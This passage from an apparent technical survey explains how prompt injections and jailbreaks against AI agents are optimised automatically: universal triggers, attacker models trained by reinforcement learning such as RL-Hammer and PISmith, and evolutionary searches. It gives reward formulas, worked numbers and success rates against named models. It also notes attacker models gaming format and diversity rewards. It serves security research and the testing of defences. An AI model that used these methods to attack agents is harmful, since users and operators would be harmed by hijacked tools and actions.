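A string optimised for a single prompt rarely works on others. Fifty such strings, each tried on 1,000 other prompts, succeeded 0.6% of the time on average. Training on all the prompts from the start, as Universal does, is slow. POUGH starts with one prompt and adds the next whenever the string succeeds on at least 80% of those already in use. Zou and colleagues used a similar schedule in 2023, but POUGH also chooses which prompts to use and in what order. It selects 50 prompts from a pool of 1,000 so that their meanings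 differ as much as possible, and starts with those closest in meaning to the target response.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, with ten harmful target responses and 1,000 test prompts, POUGH succeeded 93.4% of the time on average. The gradual schedule alone reached 85.5%, and Universal's search with momentum reached 54.3%, but Universal's search was stopped early. Huang and colleagues limited every method to 25,000 units of computation, counting each training prompt used in a step as one unit. With 50 prompts, Universal's search reaches this limit after 500 steps, half the number in its original experiments. Those experiments used five samples for 1,000 steps, which would have taken 5,000 units, slightly less than POUGH's average of about 5,600. The results therefore show that POUGH makes better use of 50 prompts, but they don't show that Universal needed a lot of computation as first published.

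The same results show that Universal's search worked much better for some target responses than for others. It scored zero on three of the ten and more than 88% on four, so very few of its strings scored near the 54% average.

POUGH's tests of the training set, all on one target response, are more informative about what makes a string universal:

| Training prompts | Success on 1,000 test prompts |
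|---|---|
| 10 diverse prompts | 46.4% |
| 20 diverse prompts | 75.0% |
| 50 diverse prompts | 92.6% |
| 80 diverse prompts | 88.2% |
| 50 random prompts (average of five draws) | 84.3% |
| 50 prompts with almost the same meaning | 5% |

Fifty versions of one question are nearly useless, but a random selection gives most of the benefit. Universal's five samples were enough for an 81% average because the test varied the data but used only seven kinds of request. Five samples would probably have done much worse on a thousand different requests.

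### Later universal triggers

Later work applies the same idea to longer and messier inputs. *LongPIBench* divides optimisation-based injections into strings made for one case and reusable separators that connect ordinary text to the attacker's instruction. Its own separator works with different injected prompts for the same attacker task, a narrower aim than Neural Exec's.

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) extends GCG to agents that browse the web. Each training case is a whole prompt, including the web page and the user's goal, split at a point in the page where an attacker could add text. The method searches for one trigger that minimises the total loss across all cases when inserted at these points.

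*SEAL* (2026), an attack that plants text in the tools an agent uses, reverses POUGH's order. It first finds a separate trigger for each context, then merges them one position at a time, choosing the token with the best average score across all contexts. Sharing a token usually makes each trigger slightly worse, so SEAL favours positions where the gradients from different contexts agree, and tokens whose embeddings are close to those in the original triggers.

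Hofer and colleagues tested a universal version of GCG on agents that use tools. They optimised one prefix and one suffix over 18 combinations of user tasks and attacker goals, and achieved a 24.1% success rate on Qwen3-4B. GCG strings optimised for individual cases achieved 23.0%, so making the attack universal did not reduce its average success on this model. A universal search took about 22 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with an hour and a half for a single case, because each candidate had to run on all 18 cases.

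Hofer and colleagues also ran GCG without its gradient, choosing replacement tokens at random, testing them on the true loss and keeping the best. Everything else was unchanged. On two of AgentDojo's four environments, about 33% of the random version's attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Chance may account for some of that difference, and the result comes from one small model. But the gradient had no visible benefit in this test, which suggests that GCG's progress came mostly from testing candidates. The random version still requires the probability that the model assigns to the target sequence.

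## How does reinforcement learning train a model to write injections?

Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model to write the planted text, based only on whether each attack worked. It doesn't even need the target model's probabilities.

Suppose the goal is to make an agent add "marigold" to the user's calendar on 3 May. The program gives this goal to the attacker model, which writes a passage. The program inserts the passage into the ferry page, sends the agent the user's request, and then checks the calendar. It turns the result into a number called the reward. After a batch of attempts, it updates the attacker model's weights and starts again.

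### Policy, episode and reward

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Here the policy is the attacker model itself, written π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, and each action consists of writing one token. *Learning to Inject* defines the state as everything the attacker model has to go on at that point: the goal g, the user's task c, and the tokens it has already written. An episode is the writing of one complete text x. It ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit, which is 30 tokens in AutoInject. Only then does the reward R(x) arrive. Training looks for the weights that make the average reward as high as possible:

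maximise over θ: E[R(x)], for texts x that π_θ writes given g and c

This formula describes a search over the weights of a model that writes strings, whereas Universal and Neural Exec search for a string directly. Once trained, the model can write injections for goals it wasn't trained on. AutoInject makes little use of this ability in its main experiments, where it trains on one pair of user task and injected goal at a time, which is closer to searching for a single string.

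The program has no gradient from the target, but it has the attacker model's weights, so it can compute how to change them to make any given text more or less probable. It needs only a rule for which texts to favour and by how much.

### GRPO with four passages

A reward of 0.4 may be good for a hard goal and poor for an easy one, so the program needs something to compare it with. PPO, an older method, trains an additional model to estimate what reward to expect. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, the paper that introduced RL-Hammer, consider this extra model unstable and expensive to train for prompt injection. Like AutoInject, they use GRPO, which has the attacker model write a group of K texts for the same goal and compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the group-relative advantage:

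Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the attacker model writes four passages for the ferry page, with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The mean is 0.2. The average squared difference from the mean is 0.015, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.122.

| Passage | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.82 |
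| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.63 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.82 |

The program now changes the attacker model's weights to make passage C more probable and passages A and D less probable. Passage B is exactly average, so it has no effect. Every token in a passage receives the same advantage, so the useless words in C gain as much as the words that made it work. Over many groups, the useless words should turn up in poor passages about as often as in good ones, so their gains and losses should roughly cancel.

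Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.001 would produce the same four advantages, and the attacker model would learn just as much from them.

GRPO also limits how far one group can move the model. Let ρᵢ be the new probability of passage i divided by its probability before the update. The program maximises the average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

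where clip holds ρᵢ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from C once it has become 20% more probable, or from A and D once they have become 20% less probable. Standard GRPO then subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the attacker model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. In ordinary training, this helps a model keep its general abilities while it learns something new.

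### Why sparse rewards stop the learning

The example was easier because its rewards were graded. With a yes-or-no check of the calendar, all four passages would probably fail and receive 0. Every reward would then equal the mean, so all four advantages would be 0. (The standard deviation would also be 0, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The four runs of the target would give the program no basis for preferring any passage, even if one nearly worked.

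If only one of the four passages succeeds, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0, the successful passage has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four succeed, the advantages are 0 again.

Researchers call a reward sparse when it is almost always 0. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attempt has a probability s of succeeding, the probability that a group of K attempts is informative is

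1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that all the attempts fail and that all of them succeed. The formula gives these values for groups of 8, the size in both AutoInject and RL-Hammer, and groups of 15:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Informative groups of 8 | Informative groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 79% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14% |
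| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

Splitting 15,000 attempts into groups of 15 gives 1,000 groups. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the attacker model will learn from only one or two of those groups. Larger groups don't help, because at such low success rates, doubling the group size roughly doubles both the share of informative groups and the compute each group requires.

Sparse reward is the central difficulty in using reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. A gradient search avoids this problem because its loss reflects small improvements, but reinforcement learning has no such loss. The main methods differ mostly in how they deal with sparse reward. RL-Hammer adds an easier target, AutoInject adds a graded reward, and PISmith changes how the attacker model explores and learns from rare successes.

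### RL-Hammer trains on two targets at once

Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, using plain GRPO with a reward of 1 whenever the target made the attacker's intended tool call with the right arguments. The attacker's success rate rose to about 60% against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defences, even after long training.

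Training on an easy target first and then switching to the hard one also failed. An attacker model trained against a Llama model still received almost no reward when training switched to GPT-4o. However, Wen and colleagues noticed that midway through training on the easy target, the attacker model occasionally wrote passages that also worked on the hard one. It then became too specialised in the easy target to build on them.

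RL-Hammer therefore trains on both targets from the start. It tries every passage on each of them and assigns this reward:

- 1 if the passage works on both
- α if it works only on the robust target
- 1 − α if it works only on the easy target
- 0 if it works on neither

In this example, α is 0.5. Early in training, two of four passages might work on the easy target and none on the robust one, giving rewards of 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the attacker model can start learning to write injections. Later, all four passages might work on the easy target and one might also work on the robust target. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the passage that worked on both receives an advantage of 1.73. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on the robust target alone left the reward close to zero, while joint training eventually achieved high rewards on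 both.

They made two other changes to GRPO. They removed the KL penalty, because the attacker model doesn't need to remain a good general assistant and even a small penalty noticeably reduced its final reward. They also required the model to mark where its injection began and ended, because its texts otherwise became very long and repetitive. The model gets no reward for correct formatting unless the attack also succeeds. When they tried rewarding the format separately, the model optimised for that reward instead of for a successful attack.

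The main test used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The table compares a plain request for the attacker's action with two versions of RL-Hammer:

| Target | Plain request | RL-Hammer trained on Llama-3.1-8B alone | RL-Hammer trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 100% | – |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
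| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Meta-SecAlign is a hardened model, meaning that its developers fine-tuned it to ignore instructions in untrusted data. For GPT-5, joint training used GPT-5-mini as a third target. Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer achieved at least 80% on every target, but their results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are lower. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

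The GPT-4o row is the strongest evidence for joint training. The attacker model trained only on Llama failed against GPT-4o, while the one trained on both succeeded in 98 of 100 cases. The high success rates are also partly due to the benchmark, InjecAgent, which gives the agent only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, where the agent can choose from all the tools in its environment, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these failures were not due to resistance to injection. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the attacker's instruction directly, as if it came from the user, GPT-4o completed it only 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

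RL-Hammer trains a whole model, but the result can be close to a universal trigger. In some runs, the attacker model learned to put the same sentences before and after every goal. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then keep those sentences and discard the model. Runs with different random seeds produced different wordings, one polite and another commanding. Unlike most of Neural Exec's triggers, these were ordinary readable sentences, presumably because the attacker model began as a normal language model.

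Wen and colleagues tried to get more variety from a single attacker model by rewarding it for writing texts that differed from one another. The measured variety rose, but much of it was superficial. The model changed capital letters and swapped words when rewarded for different wording, and put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection when rewarded for different meaning. A program trained on a reward will exploit whatever the reward measures, which is a good reason to keep the real outcome of the attack in the reward.

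Training also requires many queries. With the paper's settings, the model writes 8 passages for each of 310 goals in each of 40 passes through the data. That makes 99,200 passages, each of which has to run on both targets. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a company might notice this many hostile queries and block the account.

### AutoInject compares each attempt with the best so far

AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps a single target and looks for differences among the failures. It stores the best suffix it has found so far, x*. Each time the attacker model writes a new suffix x, another language model, the feedback model, reads both along with the goal and the user's task. It reasons about which is more likely to succeed and ends with a 1 if it prefers the new one and a 0 if it doesn't. The program reads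 off the probabilities of these two answers and uses them as a score between 0 and 1:

r_pref = P(x is better than x*)

The total reward combines this score with the actual outcomes:

R = 0.7 r_sec + 0.3 r_util + γ r_pref

Here r_sec shows whether the agent carried out the injected action, and r_util shows whether it also completed the user's task. An attacker who can't observe the user's task can leave out r_util. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 as the program uses up its queries.

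This can produce the four rewards in the GRPO example. Suppose four suffixes fail completely and the feedback model gives them scores of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. With γ at 0.8, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The third suffix now has an advantage of 1.63, so the attacker model can learn from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

The feedback model may give the wrong suffix the highest score, however. Hofer and colleagues found that a language model's verdict was a poor guide to whether an agent completed the attacker's action. GRPO can make this worse because it scales up small differences in reward. If every suffix in a group has the same actual outcome, the feedback model's scores alone determine the advantages, and γ makes no practical difference because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Lowering γ matters only in groups with mixed outcomes.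 With γ at 0.8, a failed suffix with a score of 0.95 receives a reward of 0.76, slightly more than the 0.74 for a successful one with a score of 0.05 (if the user's task fails in both cases). With γ at 0.1, a failed suffix can receive no more than 0.1 plus whatever the user's task contributes, so a successful one always receives a higher reward.

AutoInject appends its suffix to a fixed, hand-written injection, so the attacker model only has to find the suffix. It also uses far fewer queries than RL-Hammer, at most 260 for each pair of user task and injected goal, or about 32 groups. This may explain why AutoInject can keep a fairly strong KL penalty even though RL-Hammer did better without one. With so few updates, the attacker model has little opportunity to move far from where it started.

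### PISmith keeps the attacker model exploring

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a second problem with sparse rewards, which appears after the first few successes. The attacker model has only those successes to learn from, so it starts to repeat them. As its texts become more alike, it is less likely to find anything better, and groups of similar texts tend to receive similar rewards. Eventually it writes nearly the same thing every time and stops learning.

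They measure this using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. If the model gives one token 100% of the probability, the entropy is 0. If it gives one token 80% and another 20%, the entropy is about 0.5, using natural logarithms. In their experiments with plain GRPO, entropy collapsed while the reward stayed near zero.

PISmith replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which applies only while entropy is below 0.5. Without that limit, the bonus could dominate when rewards are scarce and push the attacker model towards random words. The bonus is ten times as strong when every attempt fails as when at least half succeed, so it encourages the most variation when the attacker model has found nothing that works. It still affects training when every reward in a group is 0, although it doesn't indicate which variation is better.

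The second part of PISmith gives more weight to rare successes. Suppose 1 text in a group of 15 succeeds. Plain GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.74 and each failure −0.27. The 14 failures together come to −3.74, so they push on the model as hard as the success does. Yin, Geng and colleagues argue that a failure offers little guidance on what would work. PISmith multiplies the advantage of successful texts by

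1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5

where r̄ is the group's average reward, as long as that average is below 0.5. With one success in 15, the multiplier is about 4.5 and the success ends up with an advantage of 16.7. Once half the texts succeed, the multiplier returns to 1.

In the main experiment, the attacker model trained on 100 question-answering examples against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Yin, Geng and colleagues then tested it on 13 sets of tasks, 12 of them new to it, including searches through retrieved documents and work with long texts. The goals were things like inserting an advertisement into the answer or pretending that the service had failed, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the response did this. They also removed each part of PISmith in turn:

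| Method | Average success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| PISmith without extra weight for successes | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

Giving successes extra weight did almost nothing without the entropy bonus, presumably because the attacker model found so few successes to weight. The entropy bonus, which encourages exploration, produced most of the improvement on its own, and adding the extra weight produced the rest. When the attacker had ten attempts at each task and needed only one to work, PISmith's average success rate rose to 100%, compared with 70% for RL-Hammer and 13% for plain GRPO.

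The gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer was much smaller on InjecAgent. With a single attempt, PISmith succeeded 99% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B and 95% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 98% and 86% for RL-Hammer and 6% and 11% for plain GRPO. Both remedies work when the test cases resemble the training cases, and PISmith's larger lead came from tasks that differed from its training examples. RL-Hammer may also have had too little training. It had 15,000 passages to learn from, compared with about 99,000 under its own published settings for InjecAgent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, reports that giving RL-Hammer and PISmith their full published training schedules improved both against nearly every defence it tested, and PISmith substantially.

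Training on more varied tasks also made PISmith much more effective. On AgentDojo, an attacker model trained only on office tasks succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts. Adding software-development tasks to its training from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer and more open-ended work, raised this to 52%.

### When does learning help?

An attacker could also skip the training, have an ordinary language model write many injections, and keep any that work. *Learning to Inject* tests how much AutoInject gains over this on AgentDojo's banking tasks by removing GRPO, feedback, or both. Without GRPO, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, but the feedback model still selects the best suffix so far, which is added to the attacker model's prompt as an example. Without feedback, the attacker model trains on the real outcomes alone. Without either, the program only samples suffixes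 and keeps the best.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Without GRPO | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Without the feedback model | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Without either | 90.51% | 17.36% |

On GPT-4.1-nano, every version succeeded between 88% and 98% of the time. Removing both parts gave a slightly better result than removing GRPO alone, but the difference is only about three of the 144 pairs and may be chance. Training had little room to improve the results because simple sampling already solved nine pairs out of ten.

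Repeated attempts can achieve this even if each one usually fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 260 attempts would include at least one success 93% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, that would fall to 23%. These are only rough illustrations because real pairs differ in difficulty, but sampling can be adequate against one target and poor against another that is only modestly harder.

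On GPT-5-nano, sampling alone scored 17.36%. Adding feedback raised this by 2 points, adding GRPO raised it by 8, and adding both, which makes the full AutoInject, raised it by 19, more than doubling it. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the feedback model mainly helps by giving GRPO something to learn from when every attempt fails. Without GRPO, the feedback can influence only which example the attacker model sees next.

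Training therefore seems to help most when successes are too rare to find reliably by sampling but the attacker model can still get some useful feedback. AutoInject's evidence covers only two small models and one kind of task, though PISmith's results on Meta-SecAlign-8B fit this pattern.

### When every attempt fails

An attacker model's initial success rate can be zero against the newest models. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained attacker models with PISmith and RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models from 2026, and tested them on AgentDyn. Both methods scored 0% on both models, even with ten attempts per case. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. PISmith can give extra weight to rare successes, but it had none in this case.

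The remedy is a curriculum in which PISmith trains the attacker model on increasingly robust targets in turn. After training on GPT-5-nano, Luna and finally Terra, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. Single attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time on Luna and 18.3% on Terra.

The steps between targets have to be small. When training began with the weaker GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, success on Luna within ten attempts was only 1.4%. Going straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra gave 1.6%. Before each switch, Yin, Jin and colleagues check that the attacker model already succeeds at least occasionally on the next target, because otherwise every attempt in a group would score zero. Too large a step is probably also why warming up on an easy target failed for Wen and colleagues, whose attacker model went straight from a small Llama model to GPT-4o.

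A method that scores zero on one benchmark can still work against the same model on another. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a new defence, used RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6-Luna on InjecAgent and achieved 40% on 100 new goals. InjecAgent is simpler than AgentDyn, and the easy target was a 20-billion-weight open model rather than Llama-3.1-8B. Joint training clearly failed in one of the paper's runs against a defended model, where the attacker model reached 98.4% on the easy target but only 3.2% on the main one. Once almost every passage works on the easy target, that target adds the same amount to almost every reward and no longer helps to tell passages apart. The attacker model again has to rely on rare successes against the main target.

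A yes-or-no reward can be enough if the attacker model is capable enough at the start. *IH-Challenge* (2026) used this reward to train a GPT-5 model that had been fine-tuned to remove its safety refusals. Its target was GPT-5-Mini-R, a version of GPT-5-mini trained to give higher-priority instructions precedence. The attacker's success rate started low but climbed steadily.

OpenAI has since trained a much larger attacker through self-play with a varied population of defender models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting it and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, so the difficulty rises during training without anyone choosing a fixed sequence of targets.

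In a GPT-Red episode, the attacker can also test a draft on the defender, inspect the response and often the token probabilities, revise the draft, and submit only the final version for a reward. It can therefore learn from a near miss within the episode, even if the final reward is only a yes or no. Wallace and colleagues used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, whereas AutoInject takes about an hour and a half on one older graphics card to make all 260 of its queries for a pair of tasks.

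## How does evolutionary search work when there are no gradients?

An evolutionary search varies a population of candidates and keeps the best, using only their scores. Researchers use the word "evolutionary" for methods that get their changes in quite different ways:

- A genetic algorithm cuts up existing texts, recombines the pieces and makes random edits.
- In a search with a language-model mutator, a model reads earlier attempts and writes new ones.
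- An evolution strategy adds random amounts to a list of numbers and moves the list towards the versions that score better.

The labels in papers do not reliably indicate which of these a program does. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests its defence against an attack in which a language model rewrites the whole injection at every step, and calls this attack "genetic algorithm-based". Nasr and colleagues also call their search a genetic algorithm, although a language model suggests all the mutations.

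### Genetic algorithms

Suppose a program has 20 scored candidate injections for the ferry page. It picks some high scorers as parents. If one parent has the parts A₁A₂A₃ and another has B₁B₂B₃, crossover might produce the child A₁B₂A₃. Mutation then changes a word or two at random. The program scores the children, drops the weakest candidates and repeats the process. Crossover helps when one parent has a good opening and another a good ending, but it can also join pieces that make no sense together.

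The score, called fitness, can be the probability of the target sequence if the attacker can see token probabilities. For attackers who can't, *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023) instead measures how close the embedding of the model's output is to that of the target output. If the target is "marigold", an answer about garden flowers would probably score higher than one about ferry times, even though neither contains the word. The search can therefore improve its attempts before any of them succeeds. This works less well when the target is an exact tool call, because "3 May" and "4 May" are close in meaning but only one is correct.

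### Evolution strategies estimate a slope by trying both directions

An evolution strategy works on numbers. Suppose x is one such number, and the program wants to know whether to raise or lower it. It adds 0.1 and gets a score of 0.6, then subtracts 0.1 from the original and gets 0.4. The estimated slope is the difference in score divided by the distance between the two points:

(0.6 − 0.4) / (0.1 + 0.1) = 1

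So raising x should help, and near this point a rise of 0.05 should add about 0.05 to the score. The program estimated this without using the model's internals.

With thousands of numbers, testing each one separately would take too long. The program instead draws a random amount for every number from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Call this list of amounts ε. The program changes all the numbers at once, first by adding σε and then by subtracting it, where σ sets the size of the change. After doing this for n random lists, it averages the results:

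ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (f(x + σεᵢ) − f(x − σεᵢ)) / 2σ ] εᵢ

Here f is the score, and the part in square brackets is the same calculation as before. The program multiplies each slope by the random list that produced it, averages the results to get ĝ, and moves x a small way along ĝ.

For example, let x consist of two numbers, of which only the first affects the score, with a true slope of 1. The program can't know this. Two random lists, with σ at 0.1, might give:

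| Random list ε | Score after adding | Score after subtracting | Slope | Slope × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) |
| (−1, 0.7) | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1 | (1, −0.7) |
| Average | | | | (0.625, 0.025) |

With only the first list, the program would have mostly changed the useless second number. Averaging over the lists nearly cancels those changes, leaving a change almost entirely in the first number. With more lists, the average approaches the true slopes of 1 and 0.

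Evolutionary search needs many queries. A gradient computation gets the slope for every number in one backward pass, whereas each random list gives information about only one mixture of those slopes. If the score is linear near x, then with d numbers and n random lists, the average squared error of the estimate is (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the true gradient. With 51,200 numbers, the program needs about 51,200 random lists, and so over 100,000 queries, to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient. A search can make progress with much less accurate estimates, but slowly.

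A yes-or-no score causes the same problem here as in reinforcement learning. If the attack fails after both the addition and the subtraction, the difference is 0 and that pair gives no information about which direction is better.

Many evolution strategies rank the samples instead of estimating a slope. In *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, Cai, Huang and He (2026) test one that draws a batch of Gaussian variations around the current list, sorts them by score and averages the best to get the next list. They also test a simpler version that makes one variation at a time. They used both on ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The list represented a 50-token prompt with 1,024 numbers per token, which gives the total of 51,200.

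They found that the search was easier than its size suggests, because the gradients at 5,000 random prompts varied in only about 250 independent ways, however long the prompt was. They therefore let the strategy adjust the size of its random changes about ten times faster than the standard rule for 51,200 numbers allows. Within 5,000 evaluations, the batch version reached about the same training loss as an earlier method on most tasks, though it did worse on new examples until they added another term to the objective. The score in these experiments was a smooth loss computed from the model's output probabilities, which an attacker who sees only an agent's actions doesn't have.

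### What the random changes can apply to

Adding 0.1 to the word "ferry" means nothing, so an attacker who wants to use an evolution strategy must find some numbers to change.

The program could search over the weights of an attacker model. It would add a random amount to each weight in one copy of the model and subtract the same amount in another, have both copies write injections for the ferry page, and move the weights towards the copy whose injections scored better. This would replace the GRPO update and wouldn't need gradients even from the attacker model. The injections it tests would already be text. But even a small attacker model has over a billion weights, so each slope estimate would be very noisy.

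Another option is to search for a continuous prompt, as Cai and colleagues do. Normally the software looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table and passes it to the model. A continuous prompt replaces these embeddings with lists of numbers that can take any value, including values that match no token. Someone running an open-weight model can feed in these lists directly, but an attacker who plants text on a web page can supply only characters, which the victim's software converts into tokens with the usual embeddings. That attacker must first turn the optimised numbers back into text, usually by replacing each list with the token whose embedding is nearest.

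*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) describes a program that proposes word embeddings, projects them to a prompt, runs the model on that prompt, and uses the resulting loss to propose new embeddings without gradients. Each score therefore comes from real text, but the projection removes small differences between embeddings. If one token is at 0, its neighbour is at 1, and a candidate is at 0.3, then adding or subtracting 0.1 gives 0.4 or 0.2. Both are nearest to the token at 0, so the text and the score stay the same and the estimated slope is zero. Larger changes would reach the other token but make the search coarser. Projecting only at the end would keep the search smooth, but the final text might score far worse than the embeddings did.

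Evolutionary search can also edit words directly, using random numbers to choose the edits. A student project at the University of Southampton did roughly this.

### The Southampton comparison

Sun (2025), in *Automated Adversarial Prompts Generation Against Black-Box Large Language Models*, built a framework for jailbreaks in two versions, a genetic algorithm and an evolution strategy. It uses crossover between chunks of text and mutation of words by amounts drawn from a Gaussian distribution. On less aligned models, meaning those with weaker safety training, the framework succeeded every time. On well-aligned models, with the same limit on the number of generations, the results were:

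| Method | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Black-box | 28.7% |
| Evolution strategy | Black-box | 37.7% |
| Hierarchical genetic algorithm from earlier work | White-box | 32.7% |

These results suggest that a search can do without the model's internals and lose little. They don't compare evolution with gradients, because the white-box method is also genetic. The order of the three methods is less certain. This was an undergraduate project, its full report isn't public, and the abstract doesn't state the number of test prompts. A nine-point gap could easily be chance with 100 prompts per method, but probably not with 1,000.

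In a later conference paper, *An evolutionary black-box framework for adversarial prompt generation in large language models*, Sun and Karafili (2026) report that the two versions perform competitively with a strong white-box method under similar query budgets. Their fitness score combines how close the prompt's meaning stays to its goal, whether the response looks like a refusal, and a small bonus for certain words. They also count an attack as successful if the model does not refuse.

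All of this evidence is about jailbreaking, a related task. A model that summarises the ferry page as usual hasn't refused anything, so a score based on refusals would count the failed injection as a success. An evolution strategy for prompt injection would need a different score, and its success rate might be very different.

Searches of preprints found no study that applies an evolution strategy in the strict sense to prompt injection itself, though one may exist.

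*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), a paper on indirect prompt injection in systems that retrieve documents, uses the most closely related method. It adapts the cross-entropy method, which stores a probability for every token at every position in the text. The program draws a batch of texts from these probabilities, scores them, and shifts the probabilities towards the highest scorers, called the "elite". If a token has a 1% chance of appearing first but six of the ten elite texts begin with it, the program raises its probability, and more of the next batch will begin with that token. Like an evolution strategy, this method samples at random and moves towards what worked. But it changes probabilities, so every sample is already text and there is no projection problem. This version treats each position independently, which keeps the calculation manageable, but the stored probabilities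 can't capture that two tokens work only as a pair.

### Nasr and colleagues let a language model propose the mutations

A language model can rewrite a sentence so that it still makes sense, whereas random edits usually damage it. The model can also take account of why earlier versions failed. Nasr and colleagues base their search on OpenEvolve, an open-source copy of a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs in this way. Their version has three parts.

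The controller stores the population using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid, here by length and by how different they are from one another. Each cell keeps only its best candidate, so a short injection competes with other short ones, and a promising but unusual candidate can survive even if a more conventional one scores higher. The controller also keeps separate populations, called islands.

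The mutator is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its fixed instructions describe the attacker's goal and the tool calls that would achieve it. The controller adds a mix of elite and randomly chosen past attempts, along with their scores and the target's responses. The mutator then writes eight new candidates.

After the program runs the candidate attacks on the target agent, another language model, the critic, scores each result from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues added the critic because with only a yes or no for each attack, the search would have been little more than random. They also tried log-probabilities and found them unhelpful. The critic's scores only guide the search, and AgentDojo's checks determine whether an attack has succeeded.

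They gave the search up to 800 queries for each of 80 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. These are the results without any added defence, beside those of a template attack:

| Target | Template attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

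The search needed only one success in 800 attempts, so the two columns of success rates aren't directly comparable. The median query counts, which leave out the cases that never succeeded, are more informative. With eight candidates a round, a median of 13 queries is less than two rounds. A mutator that learned nothing would produce the same median if each attempt had about a 5% chance of working, so the mutator's early drafts may account for most of the successes against Gemini and Llama. Against GPT-5 Mini, the typical success took seven or eight rounds, which gave the mutator more chance to learn from earlier attempts.

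Nasr and colleagues, who used evolutionary search against most of the twelve defences in their study, doubt that the particular algorithm matters much. A simpler version with a single store of candidates did slightly worse in a few settings. Their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspected that more parallel searching would make better use of the remaining queries. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) replaces the single mutator with teams of language-model agents that search in parallel, post notes on a shared whiteboard and look at one another's best candidates. Each team can start with a different strategy.

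The search assumes that the attacker can see the target's responses. *Learning to Inject*, which compares AutoInject with its own version of this search, points out that an attacker who has planted text on a web page usually can't see the agent's full output.

### AutoDojo works from a count of successes

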